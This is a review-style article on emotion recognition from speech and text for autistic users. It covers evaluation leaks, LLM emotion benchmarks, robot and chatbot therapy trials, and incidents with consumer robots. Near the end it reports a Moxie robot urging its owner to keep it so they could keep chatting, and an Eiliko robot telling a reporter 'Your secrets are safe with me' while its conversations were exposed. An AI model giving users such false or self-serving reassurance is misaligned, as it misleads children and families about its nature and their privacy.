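Many published scores come from tests in which the same people speak in the training and test recordings. *Beyond Accuracy* (Baah-Mensah and Owusu, 2026) tested seven systems from five papers on three collections of acted emotional speech. Each system was tested first with the recordings divided at random, then on speakers who were not in its training recordings. Accuracy was lower on the new speakers in all 21 combinations of system and collection, by between 6.9 and 63.1 percentage points.

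The system that used a pretrained speech model lost the least. The table compares it with a typical network trained from scratch:

| Speakers in the collection | From scratch, familiar speakers | From scratch, new speakers | Pretrained, familiar speakers | Pretrained, new speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 85% | 37% | 85% | 71% |
| 10 | 93% | 55% | 97% | 90% |
| 4 | 88% | 25% | 84% | 59% |

Baah-Mensah and Owusu attribute the drops to systems learning to recognize the speakers instead of the emotions. That is probably the main cause, but the familiar-speaker test was also easier for several systems because it included altered copies of training recordings. Testing on unfamiliar speakers also left fewer voices to train on, at most three in the smallest collection.

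In one of the audited papers, a system was 76% accurate when it adjusted for the average voice in the collection and 84% accurate when it adjusted for each test speaker's own average. The auditors count the second adjustment as a leak, since a system has no such average for a stranger. But the adjustment would be fair for a robot that works with one child for months, because it could learn that child's average.

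Average accuracy also doesn't show how many individuals a system works poorly for. Mitra and colleagues' best system had a balanced accuracy of 68% over six emotions, but it exceeded 75% for only about 5% of speakers in the podcast test and 12% in Apple's recordings. It exceeded 50% for about 40% of speakers. (The paper's conclusion gives about 60%, but its results reach that level only when the system is allowed two answers.) In Apple's recordings, accuracy exceeded 75% for 14% of men and 7% of women, but with 85 speakers the difference is only a few people. Some of the variation between speakers must be due to chance, because one person's recordings may contain very few angry or surprised moments.

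Emotion is harder to recognize in everyday conversation than in acted speech. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations*, Yeung, He and colleagues (2026) tested three freely available systems on 65 utterances by patients and their relatives. The two best systems gave identical answers and were right 40 times, while always answering "neutral" would have been right 38 times. The published scores are consistent with these two systems correctly identifying 37 of the 38 neutral utterances, three of the six happy ones and none of the 21 sad, frightened, angry or surprised ones, a balanced accuracy of 25%.

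The same paper also reports an average per-class accuracy of 87% for these systems. That measure counts every utterance a system correctly leaves out of a class as a success. With three angry utterances among 65, a system that never answers "angry" is 95% accurate on anger. The human raters agreed poorly with one another too, with a median kappa of 0.23, so some of the systems' apparent errors may be the raters' mistakes. The team excluded people with speech impairments or severe cognitive impairments, whose emotions would probably have been harder to classify.

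### Autistic children in robot sessions

*Evaluating the Impact of Voice Activity Detection on Speech Emotion Recognition* (Milling, Baird and colleagues, 2022) used recordings from the British part of the DE-ENIGMA project. Twenty-five autistic children, eight years old on average, practised recognising emotions with a researcher, who also operated the robot Zeno for 12 of them. Several children spoke little or not at all. The children's voices took up 2 hours 18 minutes of more than 17 hours of recordings, or 13%, which is still about twice the share in the Kaspar sessions.

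Five raters watched the recordings and moved a joystick to show how pleasant (valence) or activated (arousal) each child's state seemed. The team trained one neural network to find the child's voice and another to estimate valence and arousal from one-second audio clips. The team then tested both networks on nine new children, who had worked with a different researcher.

The detector for the child's voice performed poorly, with an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.85 for a detector of anyone's voice. Over all the recordings, including those it was trained on, the child-voice detector flagged 17,944 seconds as the child speaking, while human annotators had marked only 10,961. So at least 39% of the flagged seconds were false alarms.

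The emotion estimates were poor whichever sound the second network received:

| Sound used | CCC for arousal, new children | CCC for valence, new children |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Seconds chosen by the child-voice detector | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Seconds in which people marked the child's voice | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Seconds in which people marked any voice | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The maximum concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) in the paper's abstract, 0.263, comes from the four children whose data the team used for tuning. The same set-up scored 0.098 on the new children. Milling and colleagues print the CCC formula without the factor of 2, probably by mistake. Even if they calculated the scores that way, the scores would still be low when doubled.

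Replacing the detector with human annotations barely helped, so finding the child's voice was not the main obstacle. The labels may have been part of the problem, because the raters could see the video and could lower the valence score for a grimace that was not audible. Valence was predicted most accurately when the adults' voices were included, perhaps because a researcher's tone reflects how the child is doing. A robot that relied on this would be reporting the therapist's own reaction back to the therapist. However, the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

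The EMBOA team later ran the same voice detector on its Kaspar recordings. The researchers listened to samples and noticed that the detector had trouble with crying, singing and animal noises, probably because the training recordings contained little crying. They had no annotations, so they could not count the misses. Still, a system meant to notice distress would need to detect crying above all.

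### A story about a frog

Ringeval and colleagues ran the most direct comparison between diagnoses. They recorded 35 French children with a diagnosis and 70 typically developing children telling the story of a picture book. Some of the diagnosed children had autism, and others had a "not otherwise specified" developmental disorder, a category that clinicians have since merged into autism. The rest had specific language impairment, which clinicians now mostly call developmental language disorder, a lasting difficulty in learning to use or understand language.

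A psychologist classed each picture as positive, neutral or negative, and this became the label for whatever the child said about it. For each child, the team tested a system trained on other children. With three classes, guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 33%.

| Children tested | Trained on the same group | Trained on typically developing children |
|---|---|---|
| Autism | 41% | 39% |
| Not otherwise specified | 42% | 43% |
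| Specific language impairment | 44% | 40% |
| Typically developing | 46% | (same) |

Each figure is the best result from many combinations of measurements, so they all overstate the system's accuracy. The system was less accurate for diagnosed children, but it was also wrong more than half the time for typically developing children. Training it on autistic children's voices made little difference, though the scores were so close to chance that there was little accuracy to gain or lose.

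The labels describe the mood of the book's pictures, which may not match what the children felt. For example, a child who finds it hilarious when the deer carries the boy off, and sounds delighted, would count as an error. The experiment therefore measured whether children's voices follow the mood of a story, not whether they show what the children feel.

Diagnosis was much easier to identify from the same recordings. A classifier separated typically developing children from the others with a balanced accuracy of up to 89% (chance is 50%). *An emotional modulation model as signature* (2018) used this collection to identify autism and language impairment with 79% overall accuracy. An emotion recognition system trained on a mixed group of children could therefore learn to recognise a child's diagnostic group and predict that group's most common emotion.

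Other researchers report better results. *Hybrid model for speech emotion recognition of normal and autistic children (SERNAC)* describes a classifier for angry, happy, neutral and sad speech and reports accurate recognition. Sukumaran and Govardhanan built a system that sorts autistic children's voices into seven emotions and also looks for signs of autism. Given the audit by Baah-Mensah and Owusu, such results deserve little weight unless the system was tested on children whose speech was not in its training data.

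*The state of play of ASC-Inclusion* (2014) describes a game that uses emotion recognition from speech. The program learned from sentences spoken by 60 children, some autistic and some not, in English, Hebrew and Swedish. In the game, a child chooses an emotion, hears an example and repeats it. The child earns virtual coins only if the program recognises the emotion, so a child who sounds angry in an unusual way would earn none.

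### How a language model infers feelings

A general-purpose language model can recognize emotion without a separate emotion classifier. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* that separate encoders convert sound or pictures into the kind of internal representation the model uses for words. The model receives these representations with an instruction, such as to name the speaker's feeling, and generates its answer piece by piece. Depending on the instruction, it can produce a label, a valence score or a paragraph of explanation. It can also use context, such as a user's remark ten minutes earlier that their cat had died.

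The model's input depends on the product. *Multimodal Large Language Models Meet Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Reasoning* (Shou, Meng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes systems that work from text alone from those that also process sound and video. If a voice assistant passes on only a transcript, the model receives the words "I'm fine" without the trembling voice in which they were spoken. *VowelPrompt* (2026) measures the pitch, loudness and length of each vowel and adds a description of them in words to the transcript, which gave better results than the transcript alone. With an autistic speaker, though, the model could still infer the wrong emotion from an accurate description.

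Models that process sound directly may still rely mostly on the words. The benchmark in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) varies whether words and tone agree, because earlier benchmarks could not separate the two. Researchers differ on why models make so little use of tone. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) identifies pretraining as one cause, because it often captures emotional cues poorly. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) instead attributes the problem to models underusing information about tone that they already hold. Developers need better speech encoders if pretraining is at fault, but if the encoder already captures tone, they need to train the language model to use it.

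A model that relies on words is less likely to mistake an autistic user's flat voice for boredom if the user says "this is brilliant". It will do worse with users who speak little or repeat other people's phrases.

### Scores on emotion benchmarks

*MME-Emotion* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, August 2025) tested 20 models on 6,500 short video clips. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, named the right emotion 39.3% of the time, and the average across models was 29.4%. The commercial models received pictures and text but no sound, so their scores do not show how well they interpret a voice. Audio-Reasoner, a small open model that received sound but no pictures, scored 38.1%.

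The benchmark also scored the models' explanations. OpenAI's GPT-4o named the right emotion 27.8% of the time, but 79.8% of its reasoning steps counted as correct. GPT-4o also judged the explanations, so its own score is suspect, although five human experts who checked a sample of the judgements mostly agreed with them. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model has named the right emotion.

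Scores on still pictures of faces were higher. In *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 61.6% on about 11,000 pictures, while GPT-5 reached only 23.2%. Most of GPT-5's errors came from blurry pictures, which it tended to label "neutral". Most models recognised happiness in over 80% of cases but almost never recognised contempt.

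Newer models have since replaced these, so the 39.3% is not a limit on what current models can score. *E3mo-Bench* (2026) includes GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, and tests both the emotions people express and those that material evokes in its audience. Newer models may well score higher on such benchmarks, but a high score would not show how well they work with autistic users unless the benchmark included autistic people.

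### Where autistic speech and writing could mislead a machine

The table lists likely errors and the evidence for each. None of the evidence comes from tests of how well a machine infers an autistic user's emotion from the feature in question.

| Speech or writing | Likely error | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Flat intonation | Excitement or distress labelled neutral | Measurements of intonation |
| Exaggerated pitch | Calm speech labelled excited | Measurements of intonation |
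| Echoed phrases | The phrase's mood attributed to the speaker | Inference only |
| Literal or blunt wording | Anger or coldness inferred | Autistic people's reports about human readers |
| Vocabulary of the autistic community | Self-description taken as an insult | A very small test of language models on a related task |
| Few words for feelings | Emotion missed | Inference only |

The case for expecting recognition errors is strongest for intonation. Clinicians describe flat or sing-song pitch in autistic speech, and *Classification of Autistic and Non-Autistic Children's Speech* (2026) also lists differences in pauses and voice quality. Speech systems infer emotion from these properties. *Cross-linguistic Prosodic Analysis of Autistic and Non-autistic Child Speech* (2026) stresses how much autistic speakers differ from one another, so a single correction for "autistic speech" would fix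 some errors and cause others. Comparing each speaker with their own average should help more, but Ringeval and colleagues did this and still got low scores.

Echolalia is the repetition of someone else's words or phrases. If a robot says "Well done!" and an upset child repeats it, a model that works from the transcript receives cheerful words. Some children also use echoed phrases to communicate. For example, a child might repeat "time to go home" to ask for the game to stop, and often only someone who knows the child would recognise the request. Annotators on the DE-ENIGMA project marked echoed speech, and other researchers trained software to detect it. The emotion model by Milling and colleagues did not use these marks, so it treated echoes like any other speech.

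Evidence about blunt wording comes from people misunderstanding one another. *TwIPS* (2024) presents a texting app for autistic users and cites their worry that their messages seem blunt and draw harsh reactions unless they proofread intensively. *NeuroBridge* (2025) includes the same misunderstanding in its exercises for teaching non-autistic people about autistic communication. A language model trained mostly on non-autistic people's writing could make the same mistake. It might also do better than a hurried human reader, since its training data include a lot of direct, literal prose.

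Tests of language models on text about autism give some indication of the assumptions a model might bring to an autistic user. In *Beyond Keywords* (2025), models judged whether sentences were ableist towards autistic people, and their answers matched the labels of biased people better than those of autistic people. *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (2026) compared models with two autistic annotators on 15 sentences. Most models interpreted "Autism Speaks", the name of an organisation, as a description of how autistic people talk. The annotators also recognised when writers were applying a potentially derogatory word to themselves as insiders.

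In *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026), language models repeated myths about autism more often than people did, particularly about its social and emotional side. Users who mention that they are autistic to help a chatbot interpret them could therefore get worse inferences if the model applies a myth, such as that autistic people feel little. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same messages with and without the disclosure.

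There is even less evidence about people with developmental language disorder, because the frog story is the only direct test here and it used measurements of sound, not a language model. Someone who struggles to find words may write "bad" whether they are angry, ill or lonely, and a model that treats the word as a deliberate choice would miss the difference.

Alexithymia causes a similar problem in fluent writers. A person may report a tight stomach and poor sleep without mentioning worry, and a model could take this as a purely medical question. Unlike a fixed classifier, a chatbot can ask a follow-up question. But if it suggests "It sounds as if you're anxious", a user who cannot tell whether this is true may agree, and the model would treat that agreement as confirmation.

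## Trials of robots and chatbots with autistic users

In the largest recent trials, therapy with a robot worked about as well as therapy with a person. Most of the robots and chatbots did not infer users' emotions, and none of the larger trials shows that a robot helped autistic users by doing so. One robot that probably did infer emotions was compared with conventional therapy, not with the same robot without that feature, so the exercises or the robot's novelty could explain its results.

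### Two trials of the NAO robot

DREAM, a European Union project, developed robot therapy for autistic children from 2014 to 2019. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, the robot was meant to infer a child's psychological disposition, because emotions and intentions matter even more than visible movements when choosing a therapeutic response.

*Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (David, Baxter and colleagues, December 2025) reported the project's main results, from two randomised trials. The therapy in both aimed to improve imitation, turn-taking and joint attention (attending to the same thing as another person). In the clinic trial, 69 children with an average age of 4.4 years received 12 biweekly sessions of either robot-assisted or conventional therapy. The outcomes were equivalent, but the children in the robot group were more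 engaged. The researchers measured engagement by smiling and eye contact, according to The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026).

DREAM's clinic system used sensors including three ordinary cameras and two depth cameras. The DREAM Project describes a model that interpreted body movement and "emotion appearance cues". The system's software sorted faces into the six basic emotions and was right about 64% of the time under realistic conditions. It also estimated the child's engagement and performance on the task. If engagement fell, the robot could leave its script to regain the child's attention, and a supervising therapist could overrule it. It is unclear how much the emotion labels influenced these decisions. According to Behaviorist Book Club's summary, the project's released data cover body motion, head position and gaze but not emotion.

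The other trial tested a simpler set-up for schools and homes with 63 children, whose average age was 5.9 years. *DREAM Lite* (Mazel and Matu, 2021) appears to describe this version. The developers removed all the sensors outside the robot, which greatly reduced its ability to make decisions. The therapist judged how the child was doing and controlled the robot with a tablet.

Comparing the two trials does not test whether the sensors matter. The robot matched standard treatment with and without them, but the children's ages, the settings and the number of sessions also differed between the trials.

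Children in the simpler trial received little treatment. David and colleagues report five sessions, but in Mazel and Matu's plan the first and last were assessments, leaving three treatment sessions of about 30 minutes each. The comparison group in that plan waited two weeks and continued with ordinary special education. If the published trial kept this design, "equivalent" would mean that about 90 minutes with the robot added nothing measurable to ordinary special education. The design may have changed, however, because Mazel and Matu counted 68 children. The Star also reports that the children imitated the robot better than they imitated a person, and that the researchers regretted having no group without therapy.

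Without an untreated group, equal results are hard to interpret, because young children develop quickly and both groups might have improved as much without any therapy. The trial was also small and could have missed a real difference. If the 69 children were split evenly and the groups' average results were identical, a simple 95% confidence interval for the difference would still run from about −0.47 to +0.47 standard deviations, though adjusting for the children's starting scores would narrow it. The trial therefore makes a large disadvantage for the robot unlikely, but a moderate one remains plausible.

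### Taking the robot away

Enjoying a robot may not help a child get on better with people. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, tested this with 40 autistic children aged 5 to 9 who had owned a Qrobot, a penguin-shaped desktop robot sold in China, for three months or less. They randomly assigned half the families to keep the robot for eight weeks and half to put it out of sight and reach. Qrobot answers spoken commands, plays stories and runs quizzes, including some in which children name the feelings of people in pictures. It has a camera, but Meng and colleagues describe no function for inferring the child's own feelings.

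Nineteen children who kept the robot and 18 who gave it up completed the final measurements:

| Average score | Robot kept, start → end | Robot removed, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, rated by a parent or guardian (lower is better) | 37.8 → 32.6 | 40.4 → 40.2 |
| Anxiety and depression, rated by the child (lower is better) | 64.0 → 40.2 | 69.2 → 68.8 |
| Social motivation, rated by a parent or guardian | 35.1 → 30.2 | 32.8 → 41.2 |
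| Empathy, rated by a parent or guardian | 37.4 → 34.9 | 34.8 → 40.6 |
| Judging feelings from pictures of eyes (out of 28) | 13.8 → 13.3 | 13.8 → 16.6 |

The children who kept the robot became less anxious, while those who gave it up improved in their interest in people and understanding of emotions. One boy who kept his could answer the robot's questions about emotions, but seemed confused or indifferent when his younger sister cried. Some children asked where the robot had gone, but the parents did not report lasting distress. The children who kept it rated its ease of use 98 out of 100 on average, so difficulty using it does not explain the weak social results.

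The parents knew which group they were in, which could have exaggerated the difference, since those who had put the robot away may have looked harder for signs that their child was becoming more sociable. The eye test is less open to this bias because it scores the child's own answers, and its results showed a difference in the same direction. Eleven parents in the removal group said they had started doing more with their child, such as reading or playing outdoors. This extra attention may have caused the improvement, in which case a family could keep the robot and spend more time with the child.

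The removal group also had a longer average history of autism (20.8 months against 15.2), although adjusting for this barely changed the results. The researchers did not record how long the children used the robot. Every family already had a Qrobot, so the trial cannot show whether children who get one are better off than children who never have one.

The trial is still a serious warning for developers of emotion recognition. A robot that detected and soothed distress would probably help most with anxiety, the one area where Qrobot already seemed to help. Meng and colleagues suggest that a robot should start a calming routine and then hand the routine over to a parent. Emotion recognition could have a modest use in such a design, signalling when to fetch someone.

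### Engagement, enjoyment and learning

Many studies of robots measure how children behave towards the robot. In the 2026 study *Using a socially assistive robot to improve attention in children*, four children with substantial difficulties made more frequent and longer eye contact with the robot than with a human instructor, and all four preferred the robot. The study is valuable because it included children whom most researchers leave out. But more eye contact with a robot improves a child's daily life only if the child also looks at people more.

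Children can also stay interested in a robot while enjoying it less. *Computer- and Robot-Assisted Therapies to Aid Social and Intellectual Functioning of Children* describes a trial by Srinivasan and colleagues in which 36 autistic children aged 5 to 12 had 32 45-minute sessions of rhythm activities, robot therapy or standard care. Children in the robot group showed more interest than those in standard care, but their positive emotion declined over the sessions. A system that reported only engagement would have missed this decline. In *Psychological perspectives on robotic assisted pivotal response treatment in autism*, by contrast, children's emotions became more positive over the sessions, particularly with a robot. The researchers suggest that the children were getting used to it.

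A better test is whether children use a skill when the robot is not there. In a month-long home study by Scassellati and colleagues, summarised in Science (2018), 12 autistic children and their caregivers played games with a robot for 30 minutes a day. Like the Southern California robot, it adjusted the difficulty to the child's performance rather than mood. The children's attention skills improved, but the study had no comparison group to show how much they would have improved without the robot.

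### What the reviews found

*The use of social robots with children and young people* (Kouroupa, Laws and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 40 studies, 17 of them randomised, and pooled the results of 12 trials. Across seven trials, robots improved social functioning by 0.35 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.09 to 0.61), a small to moderate effect. Younger children benefited more.

Only two trials in the review measured emotional outcomes, although the review is often summarised as finding no emotional improvement. The two trials' pooled effect was 0.63 (confidence interval −1.43 to 2.69). This interval includes both large benefit and large harm, so the review does not establish whether emotional outcomes improved.

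The emotional outcome in these trials is usually the child's own skill at understanding emotions. *Information and communication technologies-based interventions for children with autism spectrum conditions* describes a trial by Marino and colleagues in which 14 children aged 4 to 8 had ten 90-minute group sessions on recognising and understanding emotions. Seven children worked with a therapist and a NAO robot, and seven with the therapist alone. The robot group improved significantly more on both tests, but in groups this small, one or two children with unusual scores could account for much of the difference.

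Trials typically have small samples. Bartl-Pokorny, Pykala and colleagues (2021), in *Robot-based intervention for children with autism spectrum disorder*, reviewed 50 studies of robots and emotional skills and found a median sample of ten participants. Of the autistic participants whose sex the researchers reported, 420 were male and 90 female. The review lists automatic recognition of the child's emotional state among the challenges researchers still faced.

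*Robots for Autism Therapy*, by Ramnauth, Shic and Scassellati, is the broadest review, covering 304 studies published from 2001 to 2024. Early researchers mostly ran short, tightly structured sessions in laboratories and clinics, while later ones used more autonomous robots and left them with users for days or weeks. Ramnauth and colleagues still found limited evidence of benefits that last or carry over to other situations. They also found few studies of adults or of people across a wider range of support needs.

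A trial summarised by Physician's Weekly tested what a robot adds to pivotal response treatment, a therapy that builds on a child's own motivation to communicate. It compared the therapy with a robot, the therapy without one, and usual care in 73 children aged 3 to 8. After 20 weeks, parents' and teachers' ratings of general social and communication skills did not differ significantly between the three groups. Three months later, the robot group had made the largest gains. A benefit that appears only after the robot has gone is interesting, but the trial was exploratory and had about 25 children in each group, so it needs repeating.

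*Robot-assisted therapy improves communication in autistic children* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a more favourable trial, in which a robot-led group improved more in communication and social interaction than both a human-led group and a control group. Together, the trials suggest that a robot is a reasonable way to deliver structured exercises to some young autistic children, but they do not support choosing a robot for its emotion recognition.

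### Noora and MiRo-E

Noora, a chatbot from Stanford University, trains autistic people in social conversation. Stanford HAI's *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism* (2025) describes a trial of its empathy exercises. Noora makes a remark, for example that it has been tired and unable to concentrate. The user labels the remark as positive, neutral or negative, then writes or speaks a sympathetic reply. A language model approves the reply or suggests an improvement. The researchers wrote or checked all 330 of the opening remarks.

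Thirty people took part in the trial of Noora. Half did ten exercises a day with it, five days a week, for four weeks, and the others received no intervention. By the end, 71% of the Noora users gave more empathetic replies (consistent with 10 of 14 people). Before and after the four weeks, a researcher also had a video call with each participant and worked in remarks like those in the exercises. The Noora group's scores on these calls rose by 38% on average, while the control group's barely changed.

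Performance on the call is stronger evidence than a score within the program because users applied the skill with a person. However, the call resembled the exercises, and the control group had no practice, so practice with paper flashcards might have produced some of the same gain. A later test with friends or colleagues would be more convincing.

Noora does not need to detect its user's emotions, because the exercise is about the feelings in a scripted remark. But it does assess the user's wording, so it could mark a kind but blunt reply as unsympathetic, which would teach the user to sound more like the people who wrote the examples.

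In *Towards Emotion Co-regulation with LLM-powered Socially Assistive Robots*, Li, Schijve and colleagues (2025) connected MiRo-E, a small animal-like robot, to a language model. The robot was intended to respond to distress as it happens. They tested it with two ten-year-old girls, one autistic and one with ADHD, and their families. Each girl and a parent had two 15-minute sessions to build a LEGO model. Only one of them could see the instructions, and only the other could touch the pieces.

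The robot could lead a breathing exercise, invite the family to stroke it, encourage praise, acknowledge someone's frustration or help the child refocus. Researchers watched from another room and triggered each response when they saw signs such as an argument. The robot did not detect stress itself, though it might ask, "You seem stressed—are you?" Each prompt specified the kind of situation, so the language model only had to generate the wording.

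The robot seemed to help. Both girls and one parent later took deep breaths without prompting, and when the girl with ADHD was close to a meltdown, the robot distracted her. But it also interrupted people who were concentrating, distracted the autistic girl even when it was on standby, and could not tell who was speaking. The game's timer stopped whenever anyone interacted with the robot, so part of the relief may have come from the break. Li and colleagues did not run sessions without the robot, which would have helped to separate its effect from that of the break. They propose adding cameras or body sensors so that the robot could detect stress itself.

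### The same agent with and without emotion recognition

To show that emotion recognition helps, researchers need to compare an agent that uses it with an otherwise identical agent that does not. Few designs come close:

| Trial | Participants | What the researchers compared | Did the agent infer the user's emotions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| David and colleagues, clinic | 69 | Robot and conventional therapy | Probably, alongside engagement and performance |
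| David and colleagues, simpler set-up | 63 | Robot and standard treatment | Apparently not |
| Meng and colleagues | 40 | Keeping and removing the robot | None described |
| Trial in Physician's Weekly | 73 | Therapy with a robot, therapy without one, usual care | None described |
| Stanford HAI's Noora | 30 | Chatbot and no intervention | No, it judged their replies |
| Li and colleagues | Two families | Nothing | No, researchers did |

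The most relevant trial is probably a 2008 basketball experiment by Liu and colleagues with six autistic children. In some sessions the robot adapted the game to each child's inferred feelings, and in others it chose how to play at random. The children appeared to enjoy the adapted game more. This suggests that the approach can work, but the experiment measured how much the children liked a game over a few sessions, not learning, distress or behaviour with other people.

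The trials and reviews above do not describe a larger comparison, though one may exist among the hundreds of robot studies. Other projects have built emotion recognition without testing what it contributes. *Understanding Emotions in Children with Developmental Disabilities during Robot Therapy Using EDA* presents a system that recognises children's emotions from the face and skin conductance and reports them to the therapist, but does not establish whether the reports improve the therapy. A German project that aimed to make the robot Pepper "emotionally sensitive" compared it with a tablet version, but *Stakeholder acceptance of a robot-assisted social training scenario for autistic children* covers which version people found acceptable, not which worked better. In a trial registered with ISRCTN, children learn the same social skills from either the robot iCub or human therapists, so this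 trial also compares a robot with a person.

### A trial that would settle the question

A decisive trial would use one robot, one set of games and one calming response, such as slowing down and offering a break. Only the trigger for the response would differ:

| Version | When the robot offers a break |
|---|---|
| Automatic | When its software infers that the child is distressed |
| Borrowed timing | At the moments recorded in another child's session with the automatic version |
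| Therapist's button | When a therapist who is watching the child presses a button |

The borrowed-timing version is needed because breaks may help whenever they come. It gives children as many breaks as the automatic version, but at moments unrelated to their own feelings. If the automatic version is no better, the software's inferences add nothing. The button version, in which an attentive therapist times the breaks, tests whether timing matters at all. If it is no better than breaks at arbitrary moments, more accurate software is unlikely to help either.

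People who do not know which version a child received should rate the child's distress from video, with help from someone who knows the child. They should also count behaviours such as pushing the robot away or asking for more. To test for lasting benefit, researchers would assess the children with a person, without the robot, at the end of the trial and three months later. They should also record how often the sensors produced usable data and how often the robot responded when a child was content. Otherwise, if the trial failed, they could not tell whether the detection or the response was at fault.

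To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, the trial would need about 64 children per version, or 192 in all. That is nearly three times as many as in DREAM's clinic trial. To measure immediate distress, each child could try all three versions on different days, which would require far fewer children. This would not work for measuring lasting benefits, because anything a child learned from one version would carry over to the next.

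Researchers could first run sessions in which a therapist triggers the robot's responses with a button, then reuse the timing of those responses in the comparison sessions. This comparison needs no emotion recognition software, so a clinic with a remote-controlled robot could run it now. It could also include minimally verbal children, for whom no one has yet shown that the software works.

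## Reported experiences, incidents and ethical objections

A family could have good reasons to refuse emotion recognition even if a trial showed that it helps a child through a therapy session. Researchers have asked parents, professionals and the general public about these reasons, but have rarely asked autistic users. The best-documented incidents involve companies that closed, left private conversations exposed or went to court over what a chatbot wrote. None is an established case of a machine harming an autistic person by misreading an emotion.

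### Whose opinions researchers have collected

There is little research on what autistic adults think of machines that infer their emotions, and none of the studies described below asked them. Autistic people have described related experiences, such as the strain of masking and having their messages read as harsh. These experiences could lead to opposite opinions. Someone whose colleagues often mistake their concentration for anger might welcome software that had learned how their face looks when they concentrate, while another person in the same position might not want a machine judging their face as well.

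Autistic children have mostly expressed their opinions through behaviour, for example by refusing the clip-on microphone or the wristband in sessions with the robot Kaspar. These refusals are good evidence of how children feel about wearing equipment but weak evidence of their views on emotion recognition, since a child may not know that a camera is being used to judge their mood.

For *Designing Social Robots for Inclusive Child Wellbeing Assessment* (2026), Dogan, Geijer-Simpson and colleagues held focus groups about robots that would help assess the wellbeing of children aged 8 to 11. The participants were parents and professionals who support children with developmental language disorder or children whose families had to flee their country. They discussed five proposed activities, including telling a story from a picture, a gesture game and a conversation about emotions. No children took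 part, and the study was not about autism.

Such a robot could help because questionnaires about feelings demand a lot of language. Developmental language disorder affects about one in 14 children at school entry and raises the risk of mental health difficulties, but it also makes questions about those difficulties harder to answer. For these children, the participants wanted help with communication, activities that adapt to the child, and an adult to support the conversation. Dogan and colleagues recommend human oversight, content safeguards and attention to bias. The participants were giving opinions on proposed activities, not on living with a robot.

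Parents of autistic children have similar hopes and some additional fears. Longreads summarises a 2026 story by Sara Harrison in which the robot appeals as a patient companion, available at any hour, when therapists are overworked and parents exhausted. Harrison also asks whether the approach works, who keeps the child's data, and what happens when the robot stops working.

Parents and therapists cannot answer for the user. In one study that Landowska and colleagues reviewed, children's reports of their own feelings agreed only partly with therapists' ratings, and opinions about a robot could differ just as much. More users can answer for themselves than researchers tend to assume. Dogan and colleagues cite a project in which disabled university students helped to design robots that would support them instead of correcting them, and another in which an adult with an intellectual disability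 went from research participant to co-researcher.

### The closure of Moxie's maker

Moxie was a $799 talking robot for children aged 5 to 10. According to Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’*, it reportedly analysed the child's face for emotion, and it used a language model on remote servers to converse. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing because a key investor had withheld money at the last minute. Without the servers, the robot could no longer converse.

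Parents posted videos of crying children. Longreads quotes one parent who wrote, "My autistic child is devastated." Others offered to pay much higher subscription fees, or suggested that Embodied publish its software so owners could run it themselves. Embodied started OpenMoxie to let them do this, but many parents lacked the technical skill to use it.

An owner called Heather asked her Moxie robot whether she should keep it on a shelf after the company turned it off. It replied that this would let them "keep chatting and have fun together", which the shutdown would prevent. When she said that she loved it, it answered "I love you too". Its farewell was affectionate, but it showed no sign of understanding what a farewell meant.

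The number of Moxie owners who were autistic is unknown. *How do you explain that your kid's robot friend is dying?* (Guild of Scientific Troubadours, 2024), a blog post quoting the news site Aftermath, describes the robot as made with autistic children in mind. *I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that taught skills such as turn-taking, eye contact and empathy to children in general.

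In *Rip Moxie*, Jonas, Tanaka and Su (2026) studied the closure through Embodied's public messages and users' online posts, but did not interview the families. They concluded that the company had missed several chances to prepare users for the robot's last conversations, leaving parents to comfort the child, explain the loss and deal with the technical problems. They propose that makers plan a robot's ending as carefully as its first days in the home. Online posts are a reasonable source for what went wrong, but mildly disappointed people probably wrote fewer of them.

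Yang and colleagues surveyed 72 American adults, recruited to balance gender, politics and whether they had children. The researchers found 11 relevant social media videos of the shutdown and chose four that showed distressed children. Respondents watched these for four minutes before answering open questions about who was responsible. They blamed the company most often, but also named developers, marketers, parents and the government. They were almost evenly split on whether someone should have to keep the service running. This is notable because they had seen only the most upset children, which would tend to increase blame.

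Neither study followed the children afterwards, so it is unclear how long the distress lasted. In the trial by Meng and colleagues, the parents who put a Qrobot away reported no lasting distress. But their children had owned it for three months at most, while some Moxie owners had theirs for years.

The closure has more to do with attachment and dependence on a company's servers than with emotion recognition, since a Moxie with no camera would have stopped talking on the same day. Emotion recognition may have deepened the attachment, but nobody compared children's reactions with and without it.

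### The Eiliko exposure

The robot in the October 2026 security scandal was Eiliko, the successor to the desktop robot Eilik. Energize Lab makes it as a general consumer toy, about 6.5 cm tall, that clips onto a bag, and did not design it for autistic people. According to Notebookcheck's *Eiliko*, it reacts to touch, voice and "even your mood". Its listed sensors are touch, motion and a microphone, so it must infer mood from how people speak to it or handle it.

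Working with a security researcher, Sammy Azdoufal, The Verge investigated the Eiliko robot. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that Azdoufal could access 13 million conversations from what appeared to be every active Eiliko, along with more than 31,000 children's profiles. To test the flaw, a Verge reporter bought an Eiliko and talked to it for ten minutes. The reporter asked whether it shared what it heard, and it answered, "Your secrets are safe with me." Azdoufal had the full transcript of the conversation within minutes.

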